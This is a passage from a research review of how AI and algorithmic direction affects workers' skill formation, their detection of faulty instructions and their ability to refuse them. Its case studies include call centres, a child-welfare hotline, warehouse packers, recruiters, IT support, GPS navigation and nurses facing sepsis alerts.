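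Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a set of ready-made code. Some had an AI assistant and the rest wrote their code by hand. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to the account published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The widest gap was in debugging, or working out why code is wrong, which is a skill people need to check code that an AI has written. The AI group saved only about two minutes, taking about 23 minutes rather than 25, and that difference could be due to chance. The experiment covered one short session, however, and the AI group might have caught up as they kept using the library.

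*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews this kind of experiment. The largest set of trials it covers had 1,222 participants in total. People did better at the task while they had AI help, but once it was removed, they scored about 0.42 standard deviations below people who hadn't used AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had used AI would score below about two-thirds of those who hadn't. The loss was concentrated among those who asked the AI for solutions rather than hints.

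Smaller studies mostly fit this pattern, though each has an obvious rival explanation. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who had AI help with 26 who didn't. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But the students without AI spent nearly twice as long on one task (11.4 minutes compared with 5.9), and the extra time could explain their better recall.

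In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask an AI for help only in the second. In the last phase, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody recorded who used AI, so the researchers inferred it from patterns in the users' practice records. Users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had appeared on teams for elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so they may admit mainly people who used it to practise more effectively. The study can't rule out that users turned to AI because they were already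 struggling.

Two experiments suggest that using AI need not erode skill. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students access to AI while they studied, then tested everyone without it. Students who had studied without AI improved by about one standard deviation. Those with access improved by about a quarter of a standard deviation more, and the benefit lasted at least a week. (They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.) Students who had asked the AI to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when it was taken away. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that beginners who had learned to program with a code generator did about as well without it as those who had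 never used one. A week later they were slightly ahead, though not significantly.

These results conflict less than they seem to. People who used AI for explanations or hints tended to learn, and people who had it produce the answer tended not to. But researchers usually assigned access to AI at random and let people choose how to use it, so a keen student may both ask for explanations and learn more for other reasons. If the pattern is causal, directed workers would tend not to learn, because a device that directs a picker, for example, gives only the answer and can't be asked for a hint.

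### Why advice can teach when commands don't

The best evidence that workers can learn from AI on the job comes from a call centre. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant recommended responses, which agents could follow or ignore. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to the latest version of the study (summaries of an earlier version give 14%). The less experienced agents became faster and better, while the best ones became slightly faster but their quality dropped a little.

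When the AI assistant failed without warning, agents who had worked with it were still more productive than they had been before it arrived. The gains were largest among those who had used it for longer and followed its suggestions more closely. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats this as evidence that the system did not deskill the workforce. That seems right for speed, but the outages show only what agents could do while the AI's suggestions were still fresh in their minds. The study also doesn't measure whether agents could tell a bad suggestion from a good one.

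The agents who followed the system's suggestions most closely learned the most, probably because of how it was trained. The developers used successful conversations, so the suggestions passed on the habits of the best agents. Suppose a customer can't open a file, and the assistant suggests asking which program created it before trying anything else. The agent asks, the customer answers, and the problem turns out to be an outdated program. After a few such calls, the agent knows a good opening question and, from seeing the results, has some idea of why it works.

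An instruction like "Take the item from bin 14" doesn't teach a warehouse picker a method. With chaotic storage, the next customer's item will be somewhere else, so even a picker who memorised every instruction would learn little from them. The picker also never sees whether the order was right. A postman may learn more. If the software gives him a similar route each day, he may absorb a sensible order for the streets, and he will find out when it leads to a locked gate. If the route changes daily with the mail, the pattern will be much harder to learn.

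This also helps explain why older tools did less damage than people feared. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply, and so keeps practising the part that takes judgement. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That evidence is weaker, because people in good cognitive health are probably more likely to use technology. Neither finding gives much reason to expect that people will keep their skills when a tool decides what to do and they only carry it out.

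### Forgetting a skill and never learning it

Medical educators have begun to distinguish between ways AI can leave people without a skill. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) separate deskilling from "never-skilling", in which people never develop the skill, and "mis-skilling", in which they learn something wrong and take it for real competence. For example, a new postman might learn his round from software that avoids a bridge because of roadworks. If nobody updates the software when the bridge reopens, he will keep believing that the detour is the sensible route.

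The evidence that people fail to form skills is stronger than the evidence that they forget them. In medicine, the case for forgetting rests mainly on the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling, and the two other colonoscopy studies found no decline. Outside medicine, the evidence for forgetting comes from 13 retested drivers, an accounting firm and the research on pilots. The older drivers seem to have kept their navigation skills. Some forgetting surely happens, but experts appear to keep much of their skill for at least a few years.

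The evidence that newcomers fail to build skill when they use AI includes randomised experiments, which found a large effect when people let the AI do the whole task. This falls well short of proof for directed work, because the learners were mostly studying or programming for minutes or hours and could decide how to use the AI. Newcomers can also learn faster with AI when its suggestions are informative, as the call-centre agents did. A reasonable guess is that experienced workers keep most of their skill when AI directs them, while newcomers acquire much less. The human check would then weaken mainly as experienced workers leave and newcomers replace them, as in the earlier calculation.

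### An experiment that would settle the question

An employer that runs many mail centres could test this guess. It would recruit experienced and new postmen and randomly assign each to plan his own routes or follow the software's itinerary exactly. After a year, everyone would spend a day without the software, planning some routes and judging others written by the researchers. Some of the researchers' routes would contain faults that wouldn't stop a postman from completing them, such as leaving a parcel of medicine until the end of a hot day.

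Suppose that scores run from 0 to 100 and the results look like this (the figures are invented):

| | At the start | After a year of planning routes | After a year of following the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced postmen | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| New postmen | 20 | 65 | 35 |

Experienced postmen who followed the software score 8 points lower than those who planned, because they forgot some of their skill. Among new postmen the gap is 30 points, because those who followed the software failed to develop skill that the planners did. A researcher who looked only at the new postmen following the software would see their scores rise from 20 to 35 and might conclude that the software had taught them something.

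A third group should get the same itinerary with the reasons for it and permission to change it. If new postmen in that group scored 60, the employer would know that bare commands caused the harm and that it could drop them and keep most of the software's benefit. All the groups would need the same hours and the same maps. *Smartphones and Cognition* describes an older driving-simulator study in which half of the drivers could study a map for as long as they liked, while the others saw it for 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. Any difference between them might have come from their time with the map rather than the directions.

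The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups with 80% probability takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 10² ≈ 63 people in each group. If half the staff leave every year, the employer would have to start with about 126 per group to have 63 left after a year. The employer should also test people as they leave, because those who can't bear to follow a device all day may have the best judgement.

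A second test after a month without the software would distinguish forgetting from reduced effort, which may explain the Polish result. Experienced postmen who had only stopped paying attention should recover within days, while those who had forgotten the streets would need to relearn them. New postmen who had never known the streets would presumably take longest.

Researchers could run this test more cheaply by using software outages, as in the call centre, because employers already have records of what happened on those days. This would work for postmen, but pickers in chaotic storage would first need a printed list of where everything is.

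## Do directed workers notice faulty instructions?

Workers who can spot a faulty instruction may not use that skill. Testing this requires cases in which the software was wrong, a record of what the workers did, and a way of knowing what they should have done. No responsible employer would give staff dangerous instructions as a test, so the evidence comes from unplanned software faults, accidents, and experiments on fairly harmless tasks. Most of it again concerns people whom AI advises rather than directs.

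### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most useful accident happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns public records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20. The records include earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history and mental health care. For each child, the tool estimates how likely the county is to remove the child from the home and how likely somebody is to call about the child again. The hotline worker sees only the family's highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool also flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

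A software fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reconstructs the scores the tool should have displayed and compares them with what the workers did. The fault created a natural experiment, a comparison that researchers could not ethically have set up themselves.

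The workers followed wrong scores less often than right ones, and they did best when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. They also investigated cases that should have had a flag at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

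Before they had the tool, the workers investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

The workers had more trouble with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they overrode mistaken flags more often than flags overall (43% against 34%). But this difference rests on very few cases. The three researchers reanalysed the data in a second paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), which counts only 41 wrongly flagged cases in a slightly different selection of the data. With a sample that small, the margin of error on a figure like 57% is about 15 percentage points either way.

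The second paper also compares wrongly flagged cases with similar unflagged cases. A mistaken flag appeared to multiply the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 (p = 0.02, above the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01). Those investigations were less likely than usual to lead to anything further. So the workers seem to have only partly corrected the false alarms, investigating fewer of these families than they would have after a correct flag but more than they would have with no flag.

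It is hard to say whether the hotline workers failed to notice the false alarms or noticed them and went along with them. Workers could investigate a family with a low score without permission, but they had to persuade a supervisor to close a flagged case. They also had good reason to fear missing a child in danger more than making a wasted visit. A worker who doubted a flag might have decided it wasn't worth arguing about, which would be a failure to refuse rather than a failure to notice.

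The findings about low scores have a different weakness. The fault wasn't random, and Fogliato and colleagues found signs that underscored families were at higher risk than other families with the same correct score. The call may have been alarming enough that the worker hardly looked at the number. That would still protect the child, but it wouldn't mean the worker had noticed anything wrong with the tool. The screen didn't show the inputs behind a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think that workers who could see them might have discovered the fault. Workers could therefore correct case after case without anybody realising that the software was broken.

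De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. The workers heard the calls themselves. They could open the original records, which were still correct when the tool's copy was full of zeros, and they had time to read them. Many had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well, but they can't tell from their data.

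### Packers who choose another box

Hotline workers had a good deal of authority. Alibaba's packers are much closer to directed workers, because an algorithm specifies which items to pack, in what order and in which box. The packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box.

*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* separates two reasons why packers deviate from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution. An example would be the packer described earlier, who could see that a bottle had a new spray head. In a complexity deviation, the instruction would work, but the packer can't or doesn't want to follow it exactly. For example, ten items may fit in a small box only if they are arranged like puzzle pieces. According to Miller (2020),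 in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, complexity deviations are likely when an order has many items or oddly shaped ones.

The researchers then redesigned the algorithm to account for complexity deviations. The new version predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and assigned those packages a larger box from the start. The researchers tested it in August and September 2018 in a randomised trial with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The published paper reports that, among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share for which packers switched boxes fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Another version of the paper's abstract gives the fall in switching as 30.1% to 24.5%. Miller reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, even though larger boxes use more cardboard.

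The trial shows that a company can learn from workers' overrides and change the instructions instead of punishing the workers. The redesign probably removed mostly complexity deviations, because software can learn that packers struggle with ten odd shapes but can't predict that a supplier will change a bottle. If so, a larger share of the remaining deviations would point to errors in the database, and managers would have more reason to investigate them.

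But the trial doesn't measure how well packers notice faults, because nobody counted the faulty instructions they followed. Suppose packers deviate from 58 of every 1,000 instructions, and 20 of those deviations correct a real fault. The packers caught 80% of the faults if 25 of the 1,000 instructions were faulty, but only 10% if 200 were.

Workers can also easily tell when a box is too small, and the faults they mention in interviews are similarly obvious. Tech Policy Press' *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place* reports that people who drive for companies such as Uber and Amazon Flex spend a significant part of the day negotiating with automated management tools and deciding how to get the job done. Like the interviews at Amazon, this provides little evidence about whether workers notice faults that harm only a customer.

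### Better software and less checking

Software that rarely fails gives people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a person who can either follow an AI's recommendation or make the effort to find the right answer. In a simplified version, a correct decision is worth 1, the effort of checking subtracts 0.2, and checking always gives the correct answer.

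| | AI that is right 75% of the time | AI that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value of following the AI | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Value of checking | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| What a sensible person does | Checks | Follows |
| Share of correct decisions | 100% | 85% |

The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions, although nobody has behaved foolishly. (In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI is more certain about some candidates than others, so people check only the doubtful ones.)

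Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an OECD mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them how accurate their AI was, and they practised with it on eight applications, learning each time whether they had been right. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

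The recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, and followed the AI's advice less often. They also made better decisions on average, but the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, not on a simple count of correct decisions. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that good software reduces checking than that it worsens decisions. Both groups did better than the recruiters who had no AI, and those with the perfect AI did best, even though they sometimes overruled it.

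Better software can let more faulty instructions through if workers check it less. In an invented example, one system gives 250 faulty instructions in every 1,000 and workers catch 60% of them, so 100 get through. A better system gives 150 and workers catch 20%, so 120 get through. Employers still shouldn't conclude that worse software is safer, because a system that gives only ten faulty instructions lets through ten at most, even if workers have stopped checking. But one of those ten could be worse than all the others combined, and nobody would be checking for it.

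The effect may well be stronger in directed work. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how often their AI failed and earned money for accuracy. A picker usually doesn't know how often the software is wrong, and earns nothing by finding out if the employer only measures speed.

### How much experience helps

The benefit of the weaker AI came mostly from the more experienced recruiters. They were more willing to think for themselves, which improved their results with the 75% AI. With the 85% AI and the perfect one, they did worse than less experienced recruiters because they overruled advice they should have taken.

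In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury found a similar conflict among 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The company had more than 7,000 written procedures for fixing technical problems, and finding the right one could take half an hour. A new tool read the description of a problem, listed the procedures most likely to solve it, and carried out the one the worker chose. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though the workers didn't know this figure. Most of them worked on the same four problems twice, once by hand and once with the tool.

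Only workers with intermediate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than by hand. Those with ten or more years did about equally well both ways. Those with up to three years did worse with the tool, which surprised Allen and Choudhury.

The experimenters made sure that the tool's list always included the correct procedure, so rejecting the whole list was always a mistake. Novices and veterans both made this mistake often. Novices tended to make it when the problem was hard. In interviews, they said they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right, and thought it would be easier to do the job by hand than to clean up after a wrong one.

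Veterans rejected the list about as readily for easy problems as for hard ones. They knew how one system depended on another, and they didn't trust that a short label on a screen reflected this. They also felt responsible for what might go wrong. One participant with 13 years' experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook" (a runbook is a written procedure).

The veterans may still have been the best at noticing faults. Before running a procedure, workers had to check its settings, such as the server's address, and correct any that were wrong. Among problems where workers accepted one of the tool's suggestions, more experienced workers solved more. The veterans' results suffered because they refused sound advice so often.

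Whether that is worth the trouble depends on what the faults cost. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong, and consider two invented workers:

| | Intermediate worker | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 40 | 10 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 50 | 300 |
| Total cost if accepting a wrong one costs $100 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Total cost if accepting a wrong one costs $1,000 | $41,000 | $16,000 |

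If rejecting a right suggestion always costs $20, the intermediate worker is the better choice when mistakes are cheap, and the veteran is better when they are expensive. Allen and Choudhury measured how many problems people solved, so their finding that intermediate experience is best applies to work where a mistake costs about as much as a delay. A hospital can't use it to decide who should check doses, because a wrong dose can cost far more than a delay.

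The finding also shows a gap in Dell'Acqua's model, which assumes that a person who makes the effort always gets the right answer, so distrust of the AI never does harm. In real work, the effort takes time and the person may still be wrong.

### Drivers who follow bad directions

Drivers sometimes follow a navigation device into serious danger. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) studied 158 detailed news reports of catastrophic incidents involving these devices in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*. Missing data about road characteristics contributed to more than 24% of the incidents. According to Literary Hub's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System*, wrong or missing data caused more than half of the deadly events in those reports.

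Less serious cases are common. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes a steep gravel track near Herisau, Switzerland, that is closed to vehicles. Cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck on it because drivers looking for a residential street follow their GPS instead of the signs. They then have to make risky turns to get out.

Private drivers have no punishment to fear, so these accidents count against the view that workers generally notice faults and only lack the power to refuse. A delivery driver might have other reasons to keep going, such as running late.

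News reports can't show how common such failures are, though. A driver who sees the sign and turns round doesn't make the news, and there may be thousands of such drivers for every one who gets stuck. The reports do show that people sometimes keep following the device when the evidence against it is in plain view. A driver who has followed the device safely for years has little reason to doubt it at the start of a gravel track, and by the time the track becomes frightening, turning round may be difficult.

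### An engineer and an outdated wiki

Skilled professionals with plenty of authority can also follow bad advice. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents within a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. Amazon said publicly that one of the recent incidents involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

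The same statement says the cause was unrelated to AI and that Amazon's systems let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have. Both accounts can be true, since bad advice may have led to the error, which a lack of other safeguards then turned into an outage. That fits the view that a company shouldn't rely on the person who receives an instruction to catch mistakes in it. A limit on how far one change could spread would have helped whether or not the engineer noticed a problem.

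Press reports give AI a larger role in the incidents than Amazon does. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this reference disappeared before the staff meeting about them. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* describes an incident on 2 March that led to about 1.6 million website errors, and for which an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the main contributors. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. Its statement doesn't date the incident with the wiki, so it may or may not be the one on 2 March.

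Checking the tool's advice against its source, the wiki, would not have revealed the mistake, because the wiki was out of date too and would have seemed to confirm the advice. To catch the mistake, an engineer had to know how the system currently worked or test the change on a copy first.

### What noticing depends on

To catch a fault, people need information that doesn't contain the same fault. Hotline workers had such information because the records they opened themselves didn't pass through the broken queries. A picker who compares an item with its picture on the screen often doesn't have it. Suppose a customer orders a blue kettle, but the database has the red kettle and its picture under the blue one's code. The light shines on the bin of red kettles, the item matches the picture, and the picker doesn't notice that it's the wrong kettle. If 70% of faulty instructions came from errors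 in the database, a worker who could check only against that database would catch at most the other 30%.

Workers often get their best independent information from being on the spot. A packer can feel that a bottle is leaking, and a nurse can see a dialysis catheter that the software has not taken into account. Employers who want faults caught should therefore be careful about replacing what workers can observe directly with a summary on a screen. Workers can still miss information that is available to them, as the stranded drivers did when they listened to the device instead of reading the signs.

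Relevant experience helps people understand what the information means. A driver with 30 years of experience can handle a car but may know nothing about a particular track in the Alps. The hotline workers had judged the same kind of case without the tool. Workers who have only ever followed the software lack that experience, and others may lose some of their skill if they don't use it.

People also need time to notice faulty instructions. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely on software too much. At Amazon's rates, pickers have at most 18 seconds for each item, and less than nine in peak season, which is hardly enough to investigate why an order looks odd. After the outages, an Amazon executive proposed "controlled friction" to slow people down when they change the most critical parts of the website, according to a CNBC report that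 Roytburg cites. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

Frequent software errors keep people alert, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, and people who see an algorithm repeat the same mistake come to rely on it less. But they may then start to reject its good advice too. If errors are very rare, people get little chance to learn what they look like. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people are less prone to automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. That may be why Allen and Choudhury's veterans were so reluctant to run a procedure they hadn't checked.

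Of these studies, only Dell'Acqua's varied one of the conditions while holding the others fixed. The hotline workers had independent records, earlier experience and time, so nobody knows how well they would have done with only two of the three. A typical picker has little time, works from the same information as the software and may never have done the job without it. On this evidence, pickers should be fairly good at noticing damaged or obviously wrong items and bad at noticing most other faults, but nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

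### Faults that look reasonable

The software in these experiments was simple by current standards. Allegheny's tool displayed a risk score, Alibaba's algorithm specified a box, and the IT tool matched words in a problem description with words in a procedure. When such systems fail, the result can be obviously absurd, such as a very low risk score for a family the worker knows from a dozen earlier calls.

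Current AI models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but their mistakes can be harder to see. A model can give a fluent reason for a wrong instruction, and that reason may come from a genuine document, such as the wiki at Amazon. Suppose a delivery app sends a driver to the back of a building. Without a reason, the driver might wonder why. If the app adds that the front entrance is closed for repairs, which was true last month but no longer is, most drivers would go to the back without checking the front.

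Explanations could also help people notice faulty instructions. If the Allegheny tool had displayed "previous reports: 0" next to its score, a worker who remembered the family would have seen the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this might have happened, but also that workers might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. They cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand how the system worked but not judge whether its output was correct. An explanation is probably more useful if it includes facts the worker can check against another source than if it only makes the instruction sound sensible.

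There is little recent evidence on these harder faults. The Amazon outage is a single case, and the company and the press disagree about it. Shen and Tamkin's AI-assisted programmers were weak at debugging, which suggests that they would struggle to check a model's work, but the experiment didn't give them faulty instructions to follow. No published study seems to have planted faults in a current model's instructions to warehouse, delivery or care workers and counted how many the workers caught.

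A warehouse could run such a test cheaply. The software would occasionally tell a picker to take the wrong item, and an inspector would remove it before it reached a customer. If 100 pickers each handle 200 items an hour for eight hours, planting one fault in every 1,000 instructions would give the researchers 160 faults a day. They could attach a plausible reason to half of the faulty instructions. If pickers caught far fewer of these than of the rest, results from older, simpler software would overestimate how often people notice faulty instructions from current models.

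## What happens when workers refuse an instruction?

A picker who reports a planted fault in a trial risks nothing, because the employer set up the trial to see who would report it. Refusing a real instruction can lead to an argument with a supervisor, a warning or dismissal. Some of the most detailed accounts of such refusals come from American hospitals, where nurses have the training to object and a union that publicises their objections.

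### Two sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment, so many American hospitals use software that scans patients' records and warns staff of possible cases. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes one such warning from a few years ago, at the Nevada hospital where Adam Hart has been a nurse for 14 years. An elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the software flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys weren't working properly, and he warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine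 instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, obeyed an alert that she was sure was wrong. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says the software flagged one of her patients for sepsis without taking his leukaemia into account. She said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood for a test, although this could expose him to infection, and the result was negative.

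| | Hart | Beebe |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a problem | Yes, he saw the catheter | Yes, she knew about the leukaemia |
| Refused | Yes, even after the charge nurse repeated the order | No, she feared discipline |
| Had the objection upheld | Yes, by a doctor who happened to overhear | She never put it to the test |

Hart had a much stronger reason to refuse than Beebe, because he thought the fluids could threaten the woman's life, while a needless blood test usually does little harm. Beebe may have been right to obey. Suppose she was 95% sure that the patient didn't have sepsis, and that a needless test does $300 worth of harm and a missed case does $100,000 worth. Testing would then cost at most $300, while skipping the test would cost $5,000 on average (5% of $100,000). Skipping it would make sense only if she were more than 99.7% sure. The test came back negative, as she expected, but a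 rule that sends 20 patients for a blood test to find one case of sepsis could still be a good one.

Hart's refusal might easily have failed, because one person's refusal doesn't withdraw an instruction unless somebody with authority agrees. If no doctor had been within earshot, the charge nurse could have asked a colleague to give the fluids. Similarly, when an Amazon picker logs out to avoid a bad route, the software gives it to the next picker.

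UC Davis disputes Beebe's account of the rules. It told the Journal that it recommends the sepsis protocol but doesn't require it, and that nurses don't face discipline for an override unless it blatantly violates standards of care. Both sides may be sincere, since nurses act on the rules as they understand them. If the hospital is right, it could have made refusal easier just by convincing its nurses that these were the rules.

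Both stories rest largely on the nurses' memories, and Hart's hospital said it couldn't comment on a specific case. A nurse who refused to follow an alert and then saw the patient die of sepsis would be much less likely to tell a reporter. The cases help show where a check can fail, but they can't show how often nurses who disagree with the software are right.

### Slow responses and missing alerts

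When nurses can't openly refuse an alert, some respond slowly instead. In *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason describe Maria, a home nurse who visits a man with heart failure. Software that tracks his weight and blood pressure flagged him as high-risk after he gained three pounds. Maria rushed over and found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of eating his daughter's dumplings. She admits that after three false alarms in a month, she has started delaying her response to alerts while she tries to work out whether they are real.

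The alert about the dumplings made some sense, because sudden weight gain is a standard warning sign in heart failure. Maria's delays could therefore be dangerous, since they affect real emergencies as well as false alarms. They also give the software's developers no useful information. If she could reject an alert and record "family visit, ate more than usual", somebody might notice a pattern and adjust the threshold.

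Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are very ill. Kaiser told Scientific American that its care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its tools.

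Refusal can't help when the software fails to give a warning. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the magazine of the union National Nurses United, quotes Beebe as saying that she has sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis alert ever going off. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Castillo, 2023), by the union's director, cites an outside evaluation in which one widely used warning system missed more than 67% of sepsis cases. Epic, whose sepsis model many hospitals adopted, says that the model improved outcomes in studies in clinical settings and that a second version performs better. To catch a missed case, a nurse has to act without an alert. A nurse who has learned to wait for one will do badly at this, even if she has the courage to refuse any instruction she thinks is wrong.

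Jeff Breslin, who has trained nurses in Michigan for years, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. His hospital replaced the conversation between nurses at the end of a shift with an automatic summary of the patient's record. One summary left out a medication. Breslin knew which drugs the patient's condition normally called for, so he searched the notes and found the missing one in the wrong place. If he hadn't, he told Hwang, he could have given a harmful dose. Breslin is a vice president of the union and not a neutral witness, but his example fits the evidence that people who learn with AI often fail to build the skill they need to check it.

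### What the union's surveys can show

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has surveyed nurses about AI at least twice. In the earlier survey, 24% of 1,042 nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. The union also asked them whether they could override the software, and Becker's Hospital Review gives the percentages.

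| Could the nurse override the AI? | Share of the 250 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 43 |
| Only with a doctor's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 85 |
| No | 31% | 78 |
| Remainder | 18% | 45 |

About 7% of the whole sample had therefore both received such a prompt and been unable to override it. The true figure for faulty prompts could be higher, because a nurse who trusts every alert wouldn't report any. The nurses who needed permission may also be less free to refuse than they appear. Many nurses will draw blood if that takes five minutes and reaching a doctor at three in the morning takes 20.

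More than 2,300 of the union's members answered the later survey, between January and March 2024. Half said their employer used software to work out how ill patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those, 69% said the result didn't match their own assessment. Where a hospital scored patients' risks or likely outcomes, 40% of nurses said they couldn't change the score. Where devices used images and sound to assess things such as pain or wounds, 29% said they couldn't change the result.

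Some accounts of the survey overstate these figures. Hwang reports that 29% of nurses couldn't override the system, without mentioning that this applies only to hospitals with such devices. Nogueira and Gleason write that most nurses can't override the algorithm, although both shares are well below half. Nurses who can't change a score also don't necessarily have to act on it, and can give a patient extra attention whatever the score. But a nurse who disagrees with a staffing score may receive no instruction to refuse, because the software's decision leaves the next shift one colleague short.

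The union represented nearly 225,000 nurses in late 2023, so about one in a hundred of them answered the later survey. Members with a complaint had more reason to take part. For example, if 10% of nurses couldn't override their hospital's software, and those nurses were four times as likely as others to respond, they would make up 31% of the sample. The union also had a stake in the results, as it called for an immediate pause on AI in health care when it published them.

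Such a sample can still show that the problem exists and what forms it takes. If dozens of nurses say they aren't allowed to override software, that is good evidence that some hospitals forbid it or have let their staff believe they do, but it doesn't show what share of American nurses are in that position.

Other surveys suggest that distrust of AI isn't confined to union members, though they don't measure workers' power to refuse. McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation ran a national survey for *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery*. By Nogueira and Gleason's account, 61% of its 7,200 respondents didn't trust what AI suggested. Such results depend heavily on how many respondents use AI. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* describes a 2026 survey in which 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those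 who didn't use it. At those rates, about a third of respondents would express trust if half of them used AI, but only 16% would if a tenth used it. Nurses who trust AI may also be more willing to use it, so the gap doesn't prove that using AI increases trust.

### Objecting as a group

A hospital can overrule or discipline a nurse who objects alone, but it can't easily discipline a whole ward. When Keck Medicine in Los Angeles announced that software called Clairvia would rate how much care patients needed, its nurses demanded to bargain over it. Their old system had given clear examples for each rating and let nurses add reasons for a higher one. The nurses were preparing to picket when management stated in a memo that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about nursing hours.

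Hwang tells this story from the union's side. Allysha Shin, one of the nurses, told her that the nurses were now responsible for enforcing the memo by telling managers when a patient needs more care than Clairvia's rating implies. That may be hard on a busy night when nobody is available to provide the extra care.

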